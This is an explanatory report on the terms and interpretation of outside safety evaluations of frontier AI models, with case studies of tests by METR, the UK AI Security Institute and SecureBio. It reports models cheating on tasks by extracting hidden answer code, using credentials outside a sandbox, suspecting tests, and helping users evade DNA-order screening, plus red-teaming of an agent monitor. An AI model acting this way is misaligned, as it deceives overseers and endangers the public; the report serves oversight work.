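| Model version and access | An early version, through the public interface | The version planned for release and one without safeguards, with the model's raw reasoning | The weights, and methods that a rival could copy |
| Time before release | Whatever days are left before the launch | A minimum number of working days, with more if the model changes | A launch date that doesn't depend on a late evaluator |
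| Staff and documents | Whatever the developer selects | The evaluator picks interviewees and samples records, and publishes a list of refused requests | Personal data, legal advice, unrelated products |
| Security | Vague duties that the developer can invoke at any time | Written controls, the same for every evaluator | Proof that the controls work, and prompt notice of a breach |
| Confidentiality | Everything, including the fact that the test took place | Listed categories of secrets, with end dates | Trade secrets, dangerous details, unreleased products |
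| Approval of the report | Developer approves the text | Developer corrects facts and removes listed secrets only | The same listed secrets |
| Grave findings | Evaluator tells only the team that arranged the test | Evaluator may go straight to the board and a named public authority | Time to fix a flaw before the details become public |
| What happens next | Developer "considers" the findings | Written reply by a set date, and a retest of any fix | Its choice of how to fix the problem |

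### The model, and how long the evaluator has it

For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR got the final version of the model, a "railfree" version with safeguards removed, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide for outside assessors and updated its answers to a questionnaire METR had used earlier in the year.

An evaluator needs both the version without guardrails and the version planned for release. Developers typically assess first what a model can do and then whether their safeguards are good enough (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). The version without guardrails is better for assessing what the model can do, because refusals would hide some of its abilities. Evaluators can assess the safeguards only on the version planned for release.

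The evaluator also needs control over the scoring, because a developer that chose the scoring rule could pick the figure that suited it best. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust.

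Raw reasoning helps an evaluator notice such problems. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI reviewer read GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Developers have good reason to keep raw reasoning private, since a rival could train on it, but they can let evaluators read it without letting them keep copies.

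Testers often get too little time. According to a comment by METR staff member Lucas Sato, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Six days might be enough to adjust a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again. A developer can reasonably keep its launch date when an evaluator runs late, as long as it tells the public that the test was unfinished.

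Work that doesn't concern one particular model could be scheduled at any time of year, not only in the weeks before a launch. METR's *Updates* page lists a project from October 2026 in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

### Staff, documents and secrets

Some questions about a model can only be answered by knowing what the developer did. For GPT-5, METR put an "assurance checklist" to OpenAI, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Such a checklist is useful and takes little effort, but METR mostly had to take the answers on trust. A stronger term in the access agreement would let the evaluator pick a few answers and see the records behind them, as the second AI Assurance Level would require.

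Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to share material that a developer won't hand over. A few members of the team could read it on the developer's premises under a stricter confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. Reading it on the premises seems safer for now, given how much METR's investigators worried about relying on Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts.

A developer could also show the evaluator one document and publish another. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions and published an account of how its reviews differed. METR said it would update its review if Anthropic made further changes to the public text that affected METR's opinions. Any evaluator that reviews a draft should ask for the right to do the same.

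Developers have the strongest case when the conditions they set concern security. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy it uses to protect confidential information. The top level covers unreleased models, including which company METR is working with. Only the researchers directly involved may know about these, and they use codenames even among themselves. METR still had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer about to hand over an unreleased model can fairly ask for evidence of security. It should ask every evaluator for the same evidence, because otherwise it could use security as an excuse to keep out those most critical of it.

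Confidentiality should also have limits. A developer has good reason to keep a test secret if disclosing it would reveal an unreleased product, but that reason ends once the product is on sale. If the contract keeps the test secret permanently, the developer can cancel it after a bad interim result without the public knowing.

METR's pilot with four companies had a version of this problem. METR let each participant leave silently at any point before that participant had approved the use of its non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left. METR may have needed to offer this option to get any company to join a new kind of assessment. Now that four companies have completed it, METR could reasonably ask the next participants to let it name them at the start.

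### Who approves the report

OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report before publication in August 2025, and METR said so in the report. Sato later listed what METR had removed:

- details and exact wording of the assurance checklist;
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some background on the interim report.

Sato says none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions or tone. This disclosure is good because it tells readers what kind of material is missing. The cuts to the checklist still matter to other evaluators, who would have liked to copy or criticise the exact questions.

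In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard non-disclosure agreement and reported that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what it published. The terms were the same for Sol. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidential information, that it had changed no conclusions because of the review, and that it was free to publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

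An informal understanding works well while the findings are mild. If METR had found something that could have stopped an OpenAI launch, both sides would have gone back to the written contract, which favoured OpenAI. A communications department is also an odd choice to approve the text, since its job is to protect the company's reputation. A company's lawyers and security staff are better placed to spot a trade secret.

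METR had already obtained better terms in its pilot with the four companies. Each company decided which of its own non-public information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. The later Sol test went back to the older terms, so an evaluator that obtains good terms once can't count on getting them again.

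Even the pilot's terms left the companies some influence. METR allowed them to remove or anonymise information about themselves, and pointed out a cut only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It rarely contested cuts, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant, and avoided comparing companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with them.

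Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A clause along these lines would provide it:

> Within ten working days of receiving the draft, the developer may point out factual errors and ask the evaluator to remove information in the categories listed in the annex. It may make no other changes. The evaluator will state what kinds of information it removed and whether any of it affects the conclusions.

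The developer's board should get the full text. Brundage and colleagues would also give it to regulators in some cases, and give the public a summary or a redacted version.

Evaluators working under voluntary terms can still reach unwelcome findings. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It gave METR extra non-public material to check the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic kept working with METR, which reviewed two sections of the company's next risk report that autumn. An evaluator's record of publishing criticism and being invited back is probably better evidence of its independence than the wording of any contract.

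### Grave findings and what the developer does about them

The parties should agree on what counts as a grave finding before the test begins, because neither will be neutral once the test has produced one. The definition could cover, for example, evidence that a model gives a novice effective help with a mass-casualty weapon, or that agents are operating outside the developer's control. An evaluator that finds either should be able to tell the developer's board and a named public authority on the same day, without asking permission. The FRONTIER Act would make part of this a legal duty for licensed evaluators.

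The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November shows why the authority matters. In response to the results, the National Cyber Security Centre warned that some British companies' networks could be at risk and advised organisations to take outdated systems offline. A private evaluator bound to secrecy might have needed OpenAI's consent before telling the centre anything.

A developer can fairly ask for time to fix a flaw before the details are made public, and some details should never be published. But the evaluator should be able to check the fix. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber "jailbreaks" they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not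 properly test that final version. OpenAI may well have been right about its fix, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account even though a government tester had already examined the model.

A short retest of the points that failed would often be enough. If there is no time for one, the developer should say publicly that no outsider has checked the fix. The developer should also reply in writing to each recommendation. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, together with what OpenAI had done about them. Readers can see from this, more clearly than from most documents, whether outside advice had any effect.

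Finally, the contract should specify when the findings expire. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to be published with the assumptions behind it, and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if the evaluator assumed that a particular filter was running, the developer couldn't keep citing the result after replacing the filter.

### Questions for a reader

Most people never see the contract and have only the published result. They can learn a lot from it with a few questions:

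1. Who did the testing, and who chose and paid them?
2. What was the test meant to find out?
3. Which version of the model did they test, and with which safeguards?
4. What else could they see?
5. How long did they have, and how long before release did they finish?
6. Who controlled the scoring and the published text?
7. What did the developer change as a result?

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and in what contexts its results apply. Without this information, readers could mistake a true result about one risk for reassurance about all of them.

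Two releases from November 2026 illustrate these questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Most readers will first learn of the outside tests from a news story, a blog post or a quotation from the system card, so the table starts from such accounts and lists what to look up next in the card or the evaluator's full report. An entry in the third column is not evidence that the developer hid anything.

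| Test | What these accounts state | What to look up next | Conclusion warranted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Fable and Mythos 5.2 | Tested an early version before release; the card has a section on its report | How that version differed, dates, access, who approved the text | An experienced outsider examined the capabilities of a forerunner of the released model |
| UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design on Fable and Mythos 5.2 | Both tested the underlying model before release | Risks covered, safeguards on or off, findings | Outside tests took place |
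| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra | Dates, versions, methods, results and one fix | Who paid, and OpenAI's rights over the text | The safeguards held on one dangerous task; the model without them is highly capable in biology |
| UK AI Security Institute on GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke into a simulated company network in 12 out of 12 attempts, without the public version's guardrails | Length of access, any review by OpenAI | The model has at least this much hacking ability; how well the guardrails contain it is a separate question |
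| Sequitur Research on GPT-6.2 Astra | Exploratory test of laboratory work, in simulation, on harmless organisms | Version tested, who set the scoring | Some evidence about planning and running experiments, little about real laboratories |

### Claude Fable 5.2

Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. A test of the underlying model therefore doesn't show whether Fable's safeguards work.

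This matters because Anthropic changed the safeguards. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says the safeguards are as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both could easily be true if Anthropic removed only false alarms. Readers concerned about misuse can check whether the card includes an outside test of the robustness claim.

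The same article names the three outside testers, so readers could easily credit them with its most striking safety figures, which come from Anthropic's own tests. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Both new models were also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect they were being tested, which makes every test of them less informative, whoever runs it.

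METR's results also need careful reading. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card by the writer of the thezvi blog, reports that METR tested an early version rather than the released one. The difference may not matter, since later training often changes how a model responds more than what it can do, but only someone who knows what Anthropic changed between the two versions can confirm that.

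A developer's summary of an outside test can be very short. In its September card for the previous models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarised METR's findings on AI research ability as "consistent with this assessment". Results from a test too weak to find anything would also be consistent with a reassuring assessment. Readers need METR's own account to tell whether its test could have contradicted Anthropic's assessment.

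### GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) answers most of the seven questions. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and gave OpenAI its final report on 13 November, four days before release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

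SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with all its safeguards, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, and with no biological safeguards. One of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether an AI agent can get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders to catch dangerous sequences. With only the filters off, earlier models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and carried on helping, which could still have taught the user how to evade the checks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

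The versions with full safeguards had refused every request all along, so OpenAI was repairing a second line of defence, which matters if a user gets past the filters or OpenAI switches them off for trusted customers. The jump from 2.1% to 100% on the same benchmark could mean that the model now refuses this kind of help in general, or only that it has learned to recognise questions like those in the benchmark. Testing it with new questions on related tasks would help to distinguish the two.

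Readers should remember that SecureBio received a grant from the developer-backed AI Safety Fund. The remaining conditions are in SecureBio's full report, which compares the assessment with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for transparent independent assessments. SecureBio made this comparison itself, so readers should check it as they would any other self-assessment. If more evaluators use the standard, readers will at least be able to compare the conditions of different tests.

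SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer had already changed the model in response to SecureBio's finding, but anyone deciding in November whether to use the model could not have read the summary.

The UK institute instead tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into its hardest simulated network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute called its results a minimum because the model could probably do more. The tested model had none of the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show that anyone with a ChatGPT account can do the same.

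The Sequitur test is the easiest to read too much into. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling it exploratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the results, all in simulation. Active Site's trial with novices found that clumsiness at the lab bench held people back, which a simulation doesn't test.

### Signs of a test that was external in name only

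Several signs should make a reader doubt that an outsider really checked a model.

- **Nobody names the tester.** Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found. This may be true, but nobody can ask the firm how it chose the other models.
- **The tester is a partner or customer.** The same launch coverage quotes a Mozilla engineer who calls Mythos 5.2 "astonishingly good" and has worked closely with Anthropic all year. He is well placed to judge whether the model finds bugs in Firefox, but he wasn't hired to look for dangers.
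- **The developer supplied the questions and the pass mark.** The outsider then only ran the developer's test.
- **The only account comes from the developer.** In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on Apollo Research's alignment tests begins and ends on the same page. A short section can be accurate, but readers should look for Apollo's own report before relying on it.
- **The tester reports no limits.** Every real test leaves something out, so a report that mentions no missing access, no shortage of time and no unanswered question probably omits something.

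One of these signs alone proves little. A new evaluator may have no website, and a bank or a hospital may have good reasons to keep its name out of a launch announcement. When three or four signs appear together, it is safest to treat the result as the developer's own.

Readers can also be too suspicious of developer involvement. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and labels each by whether the developer took part. Twelve were partnerships, and the three without any company involvement all covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. A reader who dismissed every test involving the developer would therefore dismiss all of METR's listed work on American models, including its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.
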